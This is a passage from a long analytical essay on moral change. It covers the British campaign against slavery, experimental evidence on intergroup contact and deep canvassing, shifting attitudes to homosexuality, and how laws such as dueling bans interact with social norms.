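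By 1792 more people had signed the petitions than had voted for the Parliament that received them. But the French Revolution then frightened conservatives into opposing nearly all reform. The government suppressed most radical societies but not the religious networks that supported abolition. Wilberforce kept introducing bills, which the Commons narrowly defeated six times between 1795 and 1805.

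Neither side had many committed votes. Wilberforce could rely on about 30 members of the Commons, and the planters on between 20 and 36, so the outcome depended on politicians who cared more about other things. After Napoleon restored slavery in the French colonies in 1802, abolition no longer looked like a French idea. Pitt, the prime minister, died in January 1806, and the coalition that replaced him was determined to end the slave trade. It first stopped British traders from supplying captured French colonies, and in 1807 it abolished the British trade.

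The law ending the slave trade passed 15 years after the largest petition drive of the period, so it is hard to say that the petitions caused it to pass. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the petitions gave conservatives a reason to concede, because Parliament needed to look responsive to the public and ending an overseas trade threatened its members much less than widening the vote would have.

### Emancipation, 1823–1838

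Slavery did not die out as the committee had expected. Planters treated their slaves no better after 1807, and traders from other countries continued the slave trade. In 1823 the abolitionists began a second campaign, this time against slavery itself, and by 1831 some 1,300 local societies were raising money and organizing lectures. That year Mary Prince, who had been enslaved in the Caribbean, published her own account of slavery (Anti-Slavery International, *Abolition and Emancipation*).

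The societies also began asking every election candidate to pledge to vote for emancipation. In 1832 an antislavery journal, *The Tourist*, printed a national list of candidates who had pledged and those labelled "irredeemable". Between 140 and 200 pledged candidates won seats. The Great Reform Act had just extended the vote to many middle-class men. Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England and had strongly supported abolition from the beginning, now made up about 21 percent of the electorate.

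Even then the new government delayed. Ministers set a date for a bill only after Thomas Buxton, Wilberforce's successor, threatened to introduce his own motion. The signatures that arrived in May 1833 outnumbered Britain's voters by nearly two to one, and more than 300 delegates from the local societies marched to Downing Street. Parliament then passed the act, which gave the owners £20 million and forced most of the people it freed into a period of "apprenticeship".

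Apprenticeship was supposed to last until 1840 at the latest. Owners treated apprentices as they had treated slaves, and apprentices increasingly refused to work under compulsion. Abolitionists told the public it had paid £20 million and slavery had continued. In March 1838 a motion to end apprenticeship at once won 215 of 484 votes in the Commons, although the leaders of both parties opposed it. After more petitions and meetings, the government gave in, and apprenticeship ended that August.

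Figueroa and Fouka found that support for abolition in a member of Parliament's constituency did not influence his position in the votes of 1833. Labor unrest did influence members' votes, so some may have used a popular cause to deflect complaints at home. The pledges and petitions may have mattered more by affecting who sat in Parliament and what the government dared to postpone than by changing individual votes. Sentience Institute, which studied the movement for lessons about ending animal farming, concludes that campaigners should concentrate on changing institutions.

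### Anderson on contention

John Newton, the slave-ship captain who became a clergyman, was deeply religious while he traded in slaves and felt no scruples about it. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* relates that he came to look back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to seriously challenge the trade. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson opens a lecture on moral progress with his case. If she is right about him, his change of conscience followed the movement rather than helping to start it.

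In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson holds that moral principles are rules that everyone living under them could accept. Philosophers usually test such rules by imagining cases and consulting their own reactions. But people with time to do this tend to benefit from the existing rules, and they bring that bias to the cases they imagine. Condorcet, a French Enlightenment philosopher, wanted equal rights for women immediately. He agreed that slavery also violated rights, yet he proposed to free slaves over several decades so that their owners wouldn't be ruined. Although he was an exceptionally able reasoner, he did not see that this was inconsistent with his position on women.

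Anderson's remedy is what she calls contention, in which people who live under a rule complain about it, demand a change, and disrupt the business that depends on their obedience. American slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Anderson replies that slaves kept escaping to the North while no free workers went south asking to be enslaved. A slave who ran away, broke a tool or left the plantation without a pass showed that he did not accept his enslavement. Hundreds of thousands of other people showed their own opposition by signing petitions or giving up sugar, which made criticism harder for slaveholders to ignore.

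This explains why another pamphlet might achieve less than a single reliable account of life on a plantation. It is less clear that contention corrects bias, because it can also work by making the old conduct too damaging to continue. A minister who conceded emancipation to keep Dissenters' votes might have been as prejudiced afterward as before. Newton, by contrast, does seem to have changed his mind. American slaveholders, who faced continual escapes and decades of criticism, defended slavery more and more openly until 1861. Contention seems to have worked best on people who had less to lose from agreeing with it.

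Anderson's evidence is also mostly American, and her theory gives the central role to people who can resist, which is a problem for those who can't. Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822 even though cattle could not demand one. Allies can campaign for animals or infants, but they can't supply the firsthand refusal that her argument depends on.

Anderson thinks that people also learn by trying out new arrangements, which she calls experiments in living. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) argues that Haiti, Jamaica and the United States each experimented with free labor after slavery, and that freed people's disputes over its terms shaped how others understood freedom. British apprenticeship can be read as another such experiment. Parliament had feared that people freed at once would not be ready for civil society, but four years of apprenticeship provided evidence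 that coercion was the obstacle to their joining it.

### Saint-Domingue and Jamaica

In August 1791 enslaved people rose in Saint-Domingue, France's richest sugar colony. They won their freedom within three years, almost 40 years before Parliament voted to end slavery in Britain's colonies. They then fought off Napoleon's attempt to re-enslave them and founded Haiti in 1804.

Animal Charity Evaluators reports a consensus among historians that the threat of uprisings by enslaved people did little to bring about Britain's abolition of the slave trade in 1807, and that opponents of abolition cited the threat far more often than supporters did. Planters blamed abolitionists for encouraging revolt.

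Later revolts helped emancipation more. A failed rising in 1823 in Demerara, now part of Guyana, made British opinion more favorable to emancipation. The largest revolt came in Jamaica at Christmas 1831, when Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, organized a strike that became a rebellion. In response, militias led by planters killed hundreds of Black people, burned Methodist and Baptist churches, and tried to court-martial two missionaries. Many Methodists and Baptists in England were about to vote for the first time, and they now had grievances against the planters. In 1832 Buxton warned the Commons of civil war in the colonies unless it abolished slavery.

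Parliament passed the emancipation act about 20 months after the rebellion began, but the Reform Act, the pledges and the great petition all came in the same period, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The rebels did create a danger that no petition could have, and the planters reacted in ways that discredited them with the people organizing the petitions.

### Did workers see slavery as an insult?

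Appiah argues that honor helped the British campaign. Britons wanted their country to deserve respect, and the new industrial towns competed to send the earliest or largest petitions. His most distinctive claim, as Davis summarizes it in The New York Review of Books, is that slavery also offended the honor of working people in Britain. The upper classes had long despised manual labor, while skilled workers and their employers wanted respect for it. Slavery associated hard physical work with people whom society had stripped of all honor. A laborer could therefore see slavery as an insult to everyone who lived by "the sweat of your brow", and sign a petition against it to defend his own standing.

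Davis considers this a valuable contribution, though he thinks Appiah neglects the Quaker and Methodist religious changes that made people see cruelty differently. The 1833 petitions had far more signers than the country had voters, so many signers must have been working-class, but their signatures don't show why they signed. Kaufmann and Pape describe working-class radicals as the weakest part of the antislavery coalition. Radical leaders accused middle-class abolitionists of caring more about slaves in the Caribbean than about exploited white "slaves" at home. So a worker who compared himself with a slave could resent the campaign as easily as join it.

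The few surviving lists of names suggest that employers were early leaders. Figueroa and Fouka studied an 1806 petition from Manchester, using a local family history society's matches between some of the signers and trade directories. Manufacturers were the largest group identified, and they had signed earlier than merchants or attorneys. Directories would have missed most laborers, so this is better evidence about the middle classes than about workers. There is better evidence about workers from Sheffield, where 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789, citing its inhumanity, even though they expected to lose exports to Africa.

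### Was slavery already failing?

If Britain gave up slavery because its sugar colonies were declining, as Williams claimed, they should have been in trouble before 1807. Seymour Drescher argued in *Econocide* (1977), whose title compares abolition to economic suicide, that they were growing. British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising. Some of that growth came from the revolution in Saint-Domingue, which removed Britain's main competitor, but planters with a growing market were not facing ruin.

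In the 35 years after Britain abolished the slave trade, sugar production fell by nearly 25 percent in the British West Indies and rose by more than 210 percent in competing slave economies. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that ending slavery and suppressing the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 percent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

Historians often quote that figure as the cost of the naval campaign, but ships, diplomacy and courts account for only 0.05 percentage points of it, and compensation for another 0.09. Most of the rest is business that Britain gave up, including 0.55 points for the slave trade and its supplies and 0.54 for exports to the West Indies. The total is rough because nobody can observe what British merchants would have earned if the trade had continued. The entries in the table also add up to 1.95 percent, while the printed total is 1.78. The gap equals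 the entry for lost exports to West Africa, which may have been counted twice. Neither problem is large enough to make abolition cheap for Britain.

Perhaps manufacturers expected to gain even if the country lost. Williams thought they wanted to break the planters' monopoly and buy cheaper sugar. But Figueroa and Fouka found no evidence that views on free trade significantly influenced how members of Parliament voted on emancipation. Until 1846, Parliament also kept the duties that protected colonial sugar, which cost consumers at least £5 million a year from 1835. When it equalized the duties, British customers bought more slave-grown sugar, and slave imports into Brazil and Cuba rose.

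Figueroa and Fouka offer a more convincing economic explanation in a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. They argue that industry gave money and influence to people who already disliked slavery and had little invested in it. Among members of Parliament in 1833, they could link only one manufacturer to plantations, compared with 30 percent of members with merchant interests, 15 percent of the gentry and 7 percent of the titled nobility. The nobility were no friendlier to emancipation than the merchants, though self-interest alone would have made them so. The manufacturers also used more language about harm and fairness than other members, even in debates unrelated to slavery.

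Figueroa and Fouka followed 9,134 parishes over time to find out whether industry increased antislavery petitioning. As Britain burned more coal, parishes with coal underground should have industrialized faster than others, and they did send more petitions. So did parishes with water mills in the 15th century, which were also likely to industrialize early. The method rules out permanent differences between parishes as explanations, but is less able to rule out things that grew along with industry, such as Methodist chapels.

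Kaufmann and Pape treat religion as the main cause of the movement. Dissenters, who were Protestants outside the Church of England, had to pay tithes to it and could not attend the universities. The Church also owned two slave plantations on Barbados. Many Dissenters saw planters, bishops and aristocrats as parts of one corrupt system and believed that God would punish the whole nation for it. After Britain lost its American colonies in 1783, some thought the punishment had started. People who believed this would have given little weight to an estimate of what abolition would cost.

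### How much of it was voluntary?

The campaign in Britain was largely peaceful, but the act it won was compulsory for slaveholders. Parliament paid them £20 million to make the act easier to accept, and the money probably reduced their resistance. The sum equaled about 5 percent of Britain's annual output, and the government finished repaying what it had borrowed only in 2015. The payment came to roughly £25 for each of the 800,000 people freed, who received nothing. Most abolitionists opposed it because they denied that anyone could own a person. Parliament approved it because its members, most of them wealthy, did not want to set a precedent against private property.

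Abroad, Britain used more open force. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that at the campaign's peak, around 1850, more than 14 percent of the Royal Navy's fleet was on antislavery patrol. Over the whole campaign, the patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people. About 5,000 Britons died, mainly from disease. Yet between 1811 and 1850 alone, traders shipped roughly 2.1 million people across the Atlantic, about 14 times as many as the patrols freed in the whole campaign. Slavers could escape a search by flying the flag of a country that had not agreed to searches.

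The trade fell sharply only after Brazil, its largest remaining market, outlawed it in September 1850. British warships had entered Brazilian harbors and burned slave ships that June, so the law was not a peaceful alternative to the patrols. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes the wider system of treaties against the slave trade as relying on military enforcement where necessary. A more critical study, *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention*, concludes from the same campaign that liberal states should use force sparingly and look harder for alternatives. Britain had tried alternatives, such as sending an abolitionist to Havana in 1840 as consul-general to press for the registration of slaves. A revolt followed four years later, and the Cuban authorities put it down savagely.

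In the United States, slavery ended through a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers and freed about four million people. American abolitionists had used many of the same methods as the British, but their opponents held more political power. British planters lived under a Parliament that could outvote them, and by 1833 they could count on only 12 to 19 members of the House of Commons. American slaveholders ran their own state governments and had great influence in Congress, and when they expected to lose that influence, they seceded. The British example shows that a largely peaceful campaign can defeat a rich minority that depends on someone else's legislature, but it offers much less hope where the people profiting from a wrong also make the laws.

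### Would slavery have ended anyway?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill used Brown's research to argue that abolition was contingent, meaning that slavery might have lasted much longer if events had gone differently. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Brown about this claim, explains the main argument. Many societies had people who questioned slavery, and slaves sometimes rebelled, but no lasting and successful moral campaign arose before the British one. If abolition had been inevitable, one would expect several independent movements, so that if one failed, another could succeed.

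Brown traces the British movement to circumstances that the American Revolution and its aftermath happened to create. The later steps also depended on luck. Pitt's death brought in a government willing to end the trade, and an economic depression helped produce the Reform Act. Abolition could also be reversed. France ended slavery in its colonies in the 1790s, restored it in 1802 and did not end it again until the revolution of 1848.

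But the argument from a single movement is weaker than it looks. For most of history there were no factories, cheap newspapers or large middle classes, so the absence of earlier movements is little evidence of what would have happened in an industrial 19th century. After 1807, the world's strongest navy was promoting abolition, and no later movement could be fully independent of it. If Figueroa and Fouka are right that industry strengthened people who already disliked slavery, Britain would probably have had a campaign even without Clarkson and his colleagues, though perhaps decades later. Haiti is a different kind of counterexample, because enslaved people ended slavery there without waiting for a campaign in Europe.

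But industry did not make slavery unprofitable. Slave-grown sugar was cheaper than free-grown sugar into the 1840s, American planters supplied the cotton for Lancashire's mills, and Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union later ran mines and factories with forced labor. There is therefore a strong case that abolition could have come at a different time, and a weaker one that slavery could have survived indefinitely. Brazil industrialized late, kept slavery until 1888 and had a popular abolitionist movement of its own by then. It is not a fully independent test, however, because the movement's best-known leader, Joaquim Nabuco, had spent years working with the antislavery society in London.

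## Does contact between groups change moral attitudes?

Familiarity alone does not produce sympathy. The planters who defended slavery lived among hundreds of enslaved people, while most of the British people who signed petitions against it had never met one. Psychologists have long argued that contact between groups reduces prejudice only under certain conditions, almost none of which existed on a plantation.

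The psychologist Gordon Allport set out the contact hypothesis, the idea that contact between groups can reduce prejudice under certain conditions, in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). He drew on studies suggesting that white Americans became less prejudiced when they lived or worked alongside Black people. Researchers usually list four conditions from his work: the groups should have equal status in the situation, share a goal, cooperate to reach it, and have the support of authorities, law or custom. Two neighbors from different groups who repair a shared roof with their landlord's approval meet all four. A housekeeper and her employer may spend far more time together, but they don't have equal status because the employer gives the orders.

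Contact might work in several ways. People may become less anxious about the other group and feel more empathy for its members. *Desegregating spaces*, a study of young people in two British cities, lists both effects among the findings of earlier research. People may also learn facts that contradict a stereotype, or make a friend. If contact works mainly by contradicting stereotypes, people should meet many members of the other group, but if it works mainly through friendship, they should get to know one or two well.

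### What the trials found

*A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) combined 515 studies of about 250,000 people in 38 countries. People with more contact usually showed less prejudice. The average correlation was −0.21, or about 0.43 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). An effect that large would raise the share of people who give a tolerant answer to a yes-or-no question from 50 to about 67 percent. Pettigrew and Tropp also concluded that the benefits extended beyond the people met to their whole group, and that Allport's conditions helped but were not essential.

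Most of these studies could not show that contact caused the tolerance. People who dislike a group tend to avoid its members, so tolerant people would report more contact even if contact had no effect on them. In *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated*, Paluck, Green and Green (2019) calculated that 71 percent of the studies in the database were surveys and only 5 percent were experiments. They found 27 experiments that had assigned contact at random and measured the results at least a day after it began.

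Contact reduced prejudice in 24 of 27 experimental comparisons, by an average of 0.39 standard deviations. But the larger studies found smaller effects, which often happens when researchers publish the small studies that worked and leave the others unpublished. Only three of the experiments had an analysis plan written in advance, which prevents researchers from picking the most flattering result afterward. The average effect in those three was 0.016, almost zero. Three studies are too few to settle the question, but many more have since appeared.

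*Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) reviews 41 experiments registered in advance, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries. The average effect of contact was 0.08 standard deviations, enough to raise a 50 percent share to 54 percent. Programs that combined contact with something else, such as job training, had an average effect of 0.13. The newest large review, *Reducing Prejudice* (Clochard, 2026), covers 61 experiments and is more favorable to contact.

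| Review | Evidence | Average effect, in standard deviations | Registered or preplanned studies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, mostly surveys | 0.43 | — |
| Paluck, Green and Green | 27 randomized experiments | 0.39 | 0.016 |
| Lowe | 41 registered experiments | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Clochard | 61 randomized experiments | 0.29 | 0.15 |

Lowe and Clochard both report smaller effects in registered studies, but Clochard's figure for those studies is nearly twice Lowe's. This is partly because Lowe counts only the outcomes that researchers named in advance as the most important. When he applied this rule to 13 studies that an earlier version of Clochard's review had also covered, their average effect fell from 0.12 to 0.04. Lowe's figure is therefore a better guide to what a new program would achieve on the outcomes it was designed to change. Even an effect as large as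 Clochard reports for registered studies would move only about 8 people in 100.

### Friends and strangers

A moral revolution requires people to change how they treat a whole group, including members they will never meet. *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020) reports an experiment in northern Iraq that shows how hard that step can be. In 2014 the Islamic State drove about 100,000 Christians from their homes, and many of them believed their Muslim neighbors had helped. Mousa recruited 42 amateur Christian teams for a two-month league and gave each one three extra players, choosing at random whether a team's new players were Muslim or Christian.

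Christians with Muslim teammates were 13 percentage points more likely to say they would accept a mixed team the next season. They were also 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim on another team for a sportsmanship prize. Six months later, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims every week.

Mousa also gave each player an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city a 40-minute drive away, and invited everyone to a dinner where they would meet Muslim players' families. Players from mixed teams were not detectably more likely than other players to use the voucher or attend the dinner. The voucher was a demanding test because a man could like his Muslim teammates and still think Mosul was dangerous, but the dinner was a fairer one. Players from mixed teams also blamed Muslim civilians for Christian suffering as much as other players did, although they agreed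 more strongly that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions were arbitrary.

Lowe found a similar pattern when he compared outcomes within the same experiment. Contact improved attitudes and behavior toward the group as a whole by 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations less than it improved outcomes that included the people participants had met. The size of this gap is uncertain, because only a few experiments measured both kinds and Clochard finds that contact works for both.

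Spending more time together does not reliably change people's attitudes. In Norway, the army randomly assigned recruits to shared rooms for eight weeks. Those who lived with members of ethnic minorities came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, but were no more likely to think that immigrants made Norway a better place to live. Men who shared rooms with women held more egalitarian views afterward, but the difference was gone six months later. In Hungary, researchers randomly assigned classroom seats to more than 2,000 students. After several hundred hours beside a classmate from the other ethnic group, students showed no detectable change in discrimination against that group or in friendships with its members.

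### When contact fails or hardens hostility

Allport never thought that proximity alone would reduce prejudice. He wrote of casual contact, "the more contact the more trouble." Paluck and colleagues cite an American experiment in which Spanish speakers were randomly assigned to wait at commuter train stations. The other passengers saw and heard them without interacting with them, and became more prejudiced. Segregation tends to produce this kind of contact, because people notice the other group without getting to know anyone in it.

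Competition can also reduce the benefits of contact. Lowe assigned Indian men at random to cricket teams of one caste or several, and varied which castes they played against. Men with teammates from other castes later chose about 50 percent more players from other castes for a future team. Playing against other castes seemed to have a negative effect, though the estimate was imprecise. Equal status may help the benefits last. In Mexico, supporters of rival parties worked in pairs on a ten-minute task. In some pairs, both partners' answers counted equally toward their reward, while in others only one partner's answers counted. Both arrangements increased tolerance at first, but the effect lasted only when the answers counted equally.

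In a factory experiment in West Bengal, Hindus who worked in mixed teams with Muslims became more favorable to them only if their tasks required constant coordination. Mixing the teams also reduced output on those tasks, which suggests that contact doesn't have to be pleasant to improve attitudes. The workers may have had to learn to deal with one another because they couldn't do the job otherwise.

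Lowe found that the in-person programs that met all four of Allport's conditions were no more effective than the rest. Clochard found larger effects where authorities gave stronger support, but smaller ones where the groups shared a goal. The second result is only a correlation, and it could arise if researchers wrote up studies of groups without a shared goal only when the results were impressive.

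Well-designed contact can even backfire. Lebanese and Syrian teenagers who attended mixed classes for 12 weeks expressed less prejudice, but were five points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. At a youth camp in India, boys on teams with more members of the other religion were less willing to play with a stranger of that religion. Both negative results came from the dominant group, the Lebanese and the Hindus, which matters because a moral revolution usually depends on changing that group. Lowe's estimates imply that about a quarter of future programs would do harm, though usually not much.

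Conquest and slavery reverse Allport's conditions, and no experiment can reproduce either. A planter met enslaved people only in roles he forced on them, his interests opposed theirs, and the law supported him. Allport worried that such contact would confirm a hierarchy. Foreign armies also exposed Chinese reformers to European opinion about footbinding, but the reformers responded out of national shame, which didn't require friendship with Europeans. *The enduring power of social context*, by Afandiyev and Penić, suggests that contact after a war does more good among people who had good relations with the other group before the fighting, though the evidence is correlational.

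### Ten minutes on a doorstep

Deep canvassing is a way of changing minds through a long, nonjudgmental conversation at someone's front door. An early study of it, published in the journal *Science* in 2014, claimed that one conversation with a gay canvasser could increase a voter's support for same-sex marriage for months. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, working with a colleague, found strong signs that the data were invented, and *Science* retracted the study in 2015.

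Broockman and Kalla then ran a trial of their own in Miami. Canvassers asked voters what they thought about transgender people and listened without arguing. They asked each voter to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might feel the same way. The conversation took about ten minutes. A comparison group talked about recycling instead. Lowe (2024), in an earlier draft of *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, reports that the conversations about transgender people increased tolerance by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and that the effect lasted at least three months.

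In 2020 Kalla and Broockman published three more experiments, on attitudes to immigrants and transgender people. The method worked again, but Lowe puts the effects at roughly half the original size. In one experiment, a version that kept the arguments but removed the exchange of personal experiences had no effect.

Deep canvassing changed attitudes mostly through the conversation itself, although some of the canvassers were transgender or immigrants. In Miami, canvassers who were not transgender did about as well as those who were. Lowe reanalyzed the data and found that meeting a transgender canvasser had a small effect of its own (about 0.1 standard deviations) at the first follow-up and none later. Meeting an immigrant canvasser made attitudes very slightly worse. These results leave open whether a canvasser or an AI needs to belong to the group at all.

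These are still effects on survey answers. An experiment in Chennai, India, that Lowe also describes measured a decision with practical consequences. People chose a worker to make a free grocery delivery to them, and those in the control group were 32 percent less likely to choose a transgender worker than a non-transgender worker. Participants who first discussed such choices with two neighbors did not discriminate at all. People who only listened to a discussion changed about as much.

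Moral arguments were persuasive in Chennai, although they had failed on American doorsteps, perhaps because the speakers in Chennai were neighbors. When a neighbor makes the argument, listeners also learn that someone whose opinion matters locally accepts the group, much as Saudi men learned from the true figures that others supported women working. The people with favorable views in Chennai also spoke up more. In a neighborhood where hostile people spoke up more, the same discussion might have increased discrimination.

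### Why attitudes to homosexuality changed

Attitudes to homosexuality have changed faster than almost any other moral opinion in long-running polls. In the General Social Survey, a large American survey, about 11 percent of respondents in 1973, the first year of the question, said that sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all." Disapproval grew in the 1980s, during the AIDS epidemic, but then fell, and by 2018 about 58 percent gave that answer. The British Social Attitudes survey shows a similar pattern, with the share giving the same answer falling from 17 percent in 1983 to 11 percent in 1987, then rising to 67 percent in 2022.

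Cohort replacement, in which older people die and younger ones with different views take their place, explains only some of this. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 percent of adults are replaced over 20 years, and that 70 percent of the newcomers accept same-sex marriage, compared with 15 percent of those who died. Replacement alone would then raise support by 0.3 × 55, or 16.5 points. Gallup recorded a rise of 33 points in 19 years, from 27 percent in 1996 to 60 percent in 2015. The sociologist Dawn Baunach analyzed General Social Survey data from 1988 to 2010 and found that most of the change in support for same-sex marriage came from people changing their minds.

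Many of those people had learned that someone they knew was gay. Pew Research Center found that 61 percent of Americans knew a gay or lesbian person in 1993 and 87 percent did in 2013. Tolerant people are more likely to hear such news, so a link between knowing a gay person and being tolerant could again reflect selection. Daniel DellaPosta tried to avoid this problem in *Gay Acquaintanceship and Attitudes toward Homosexuality* (2018) by using interviews with the same people over several years. Those who knew a gay person in 2006 later moved further toward supporting same-sex marriage than those who did not. This is better evidence than a single survey, but people open to change may already have had more gay acquaintances.

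Randomized evidence is scarce. Of the 27 experiments that Paluck and colleagues reviewed, only two concerned gay men or lesbians. One took place in an ordinary college lecture, and the other brought lesbian, gay and bisexual volunteers together with straight teachers in an evangelical Christian community for nine hours of discussion over two months. In an older experiment, from 1986, a gay man answered questions for 90 minutes in a college class on "deviant behavior." The 35 students became less hostile, but the researchers tested them within the hour, so the result doesn't show whether the change lasted.

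Coming out may have had larger effects than Lowe's average, though no trial has tested this. In most trials, people knew from the start that they were meeting members of the other group, as the Iraqi players knew that their new teammates were Muslim. But a mother whose son comes out already loves him, and a man whose colleague comes out has already worked with her as an equal for years, so they have to fit the new fact into an existing relationship. Gay people are also born into families of every class, religion and region, so segregation could not keep them apart from everyone else as it could an ethnic minority.

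Contact with openly gay people increased partly because a movement encouraged it. In the 1970s, gay activists began urging people to come out so that others would see how many gay people they knew, and AIDS made this more urgent. *Coming Out in America* (2019), by Raquel Fernández, Sahar Parsa and Martina Viarengo, found that approval of same-sex relationships rose more in states with higher AIDS rates. They argue that the epidemic pushed people to come out and organize, and that the 1992 presidential election and the dispute over gay soldiers then made gay rights a national issue. States with high AIDS rates also differed in other ways, but the comparison accounts for differences that stayed constant over time.

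Seeing gay characters on television may have substituted for knowing gay people. In a 2006 study of 245 students, those who watched more of *Will & Grace*, a comedy with gay leading characters, were less prejudiced against gay people, especially if they knew few. But students who were already hostile to gay people were unlikely to choose the show. Television executives also had more reason to broadcast such a program once part of the audience was ready for it. These portrayals probably reinforced a change that was already under way, and the evidence that they started it is weak.

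Part of the change has recently reversed in the United States. Gallup found that 71 percent of Americans considered gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable in 2022, but 64 percent did in 2023 and 2025. Support for same-sex marriage fell only from 71 to 68 percent between 2023 and 2025, but among Republicans it fell from 55 percent in 2022 to 41 percent in 2025. Republicans are unlikely to have lost much contact with gay relatives and colleagues in three years, so party identity is a more likely reason for the decline. Contact therefore did not make the new attitudes permanent, even among people who presumably still had it.

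### Novels and travel

People can also get to know a group through books. The historian Lynn Hunt argued in *Inventing Human Rights* (2007) that 18th-century novels helped readers see people unlike themselves as equals. Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740) consists largely of letters by a servant whose employer tries to seduce her. Readers followed her thoughts, and many wept over her. Hunt thinks this experience trained them to imagine that a servant or a prisoner had feelings like their own, and so prepared them to oppose judicial torture and accept the idea of human rights. Steven Pinker took up the argument in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) and argued that travel and cheap print also contributed.

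The main evidence that novels changed moral attitudes is that literacy and novel reading spread before many of the humanitarian reforms of the late 18th century. But trade, newspapers and religious dissent were growing in the same period and could also have caused the reforms. Readers' letters show that novels moved people, but not that those people then treated servants or prisoners any better. Thomas Jefferson, for example, recommended the novelist Laurence Sterne's writings as the best course in morality ever written, yet he owned hundreds of people during his life.

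Modern experiments give the idea limited support. A 2013 study in *Science* reported that reading a few pages of literary fiction made people better at judging others' emotions, but later attempts to repeat it failed. Dodell-Feder and Tamir combined 14 experiments in 2018 and found an average improvement of about 0.15 standard deviations. The tests mostly measured how well people understood others, a skill that can also be used to cheat them. A lifetime of reading novels might have a larger effect than one sitting, but no randomized experiment has tested this.

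The case that travel changed moral attitudes is weaker than the case for novels. Slave-ship captains were among the best-traveled people of their time, and they met Africans under the worst conditions for contact. The case for first-person accounts by people such as Olaudah Equiano and Mary Prince is stronger than for novels or travel, because these accounts described slavery directly to readers who could petition against it. Historians could test part of Hunt's argument about novels by checking whether British towns with early lending libraries sent more antislavery petitions than towns with similar industry and as many Dissenters.

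## Do laws and institutions lead moral change or follow it?

Laws have a mixed record in past moral revolutions. Gentlemen ignored bans on dueling for two centuries, and Chinese families kept binding girls' feet despite repeated edicts against it. But the British act of 1833 ended colonial slavery within five years. Parliament could outvote the planters and compensated them, which explains some of the difference. A rule can also change what people do in ways that have little to do with punishment.

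A ban on smoking in restaurants can work in at least four ways. A fine makes it more expensive to smoke there. Smokers can also infer from the ban that most people would rather they didn't, which is the expressive effect of law. Someone who never dared to object can now send a friend outside and blame the law. And if a restaurant chain cuts its managers' bonuses when customers complain about smoke, the managers have a reason to enforce the ban even when no inspector comes.

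Of the four, only the fine is force in itself. A government can signal disapproval without any penalty, for example through a parliamentary resolution. The excuse is harder to classify, since the friend may accept it partly because the fine exists. Withholding a manager's bonus isn't force, because the manager can choose to go without it, but some institutions also use compulsion, as when an army court-martials an officer.

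### A respectable reason to refuse

In *Social Meaning and Social Norms*, the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1996) argues that penalties for dueling failed because of what refusing a challenge meant to other gentlemen. A man who accepted a challenge was already risking his life for his honor. A ban added a small risk of jail, which Lessig considers no different in kind from the added danger of more accurate weapons. Since the duel tested whether a man would face danger, he could not cite the extra danger as a reason to refuse. Madisonian's *Is Dueling the Answer?* (2008) illustrates this with an imagined conversation in which the challenged man points out that they could be jailed or hanged if one of them dies, and the challenger replies that the man is a coward, just as he had thought.

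Lessig compares the ban with a rule that bars duelists from public office. This penalty is milder on paper, but a gentleman had a duty to serve his community, and he could not do that if he lost the right to hold office. When he refused a challenge, other people could no longer be sure whether he was afraid or was putting his public duty first. Lessig calls this "ambiguation". Because the reason for a refusal is unclear, refusing does less damage to his honor. Disqualification is still a legal penalty, and therefore force as defined here, but it works mainly by giving him an excuse to refuse.

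Lessig argues more generally that how bad an act is for someone depends on what people take it to mean. In 1856 Congressman Preston Brooks beat Senator Charles Sumner with a cane on the floor of the US Senate. Masters caned slaves, so by caning Sumner instead of challenging him to a duel, Brooks treated him as an inferior rather than an equal. Lessig thinks a man might plausibly have been worse off after a caning than after being wounded in a duel.

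He explains disqualification in terms of incentives and gives no figures on how many duels such rules prevented. American experience suggests that the rules were not enough. Several Southern states barred duelists from office (Kentucky officials still swear that they have not fought a duel), but Southerners kept dueling up to the Civil War. Disqualification gives a man an excuse to refuse a duel, but the excuse is useful only if the people whose respect matters to him accept it, and it does little for a young man with no prospect of office. The British army's 1844 Articles of War had an advantage because the excuse came from the institution that had previously punished officers for refusing.

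### When nobody reports the offense

Penalties also fail when the authorities never hear about the offense. Louis XIII and Louis XIV had some officers executed for dueling, but most duels took place out of official sight, and only the duelists and their friends knew about them. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson modeled this problem mathematically in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (2014). In their model, people choose how far to take some behavior and are then randomly paired with partners. Each person loses something if the two behave differently. The government catches a few offenders itself but relies on partners to report the rest. Lawbreakers don't report anyone, because an investigation would expose them too.

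A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the speed of a legal change matters. Suppose each new firm pairs with an established one, and every established firm takes 50 percent of its payments in cash, which makes it easy to evade tax. If the partners take different shares in cash, each loses a sum in pounds equal to the square of the gap in percentage points. The government wants to limit cash to 10 percent. It leaves established firms alone but inspects 5 percent of new ones. Any new firm it catches exceeding the limit must comply and pay a £2,000 fine.

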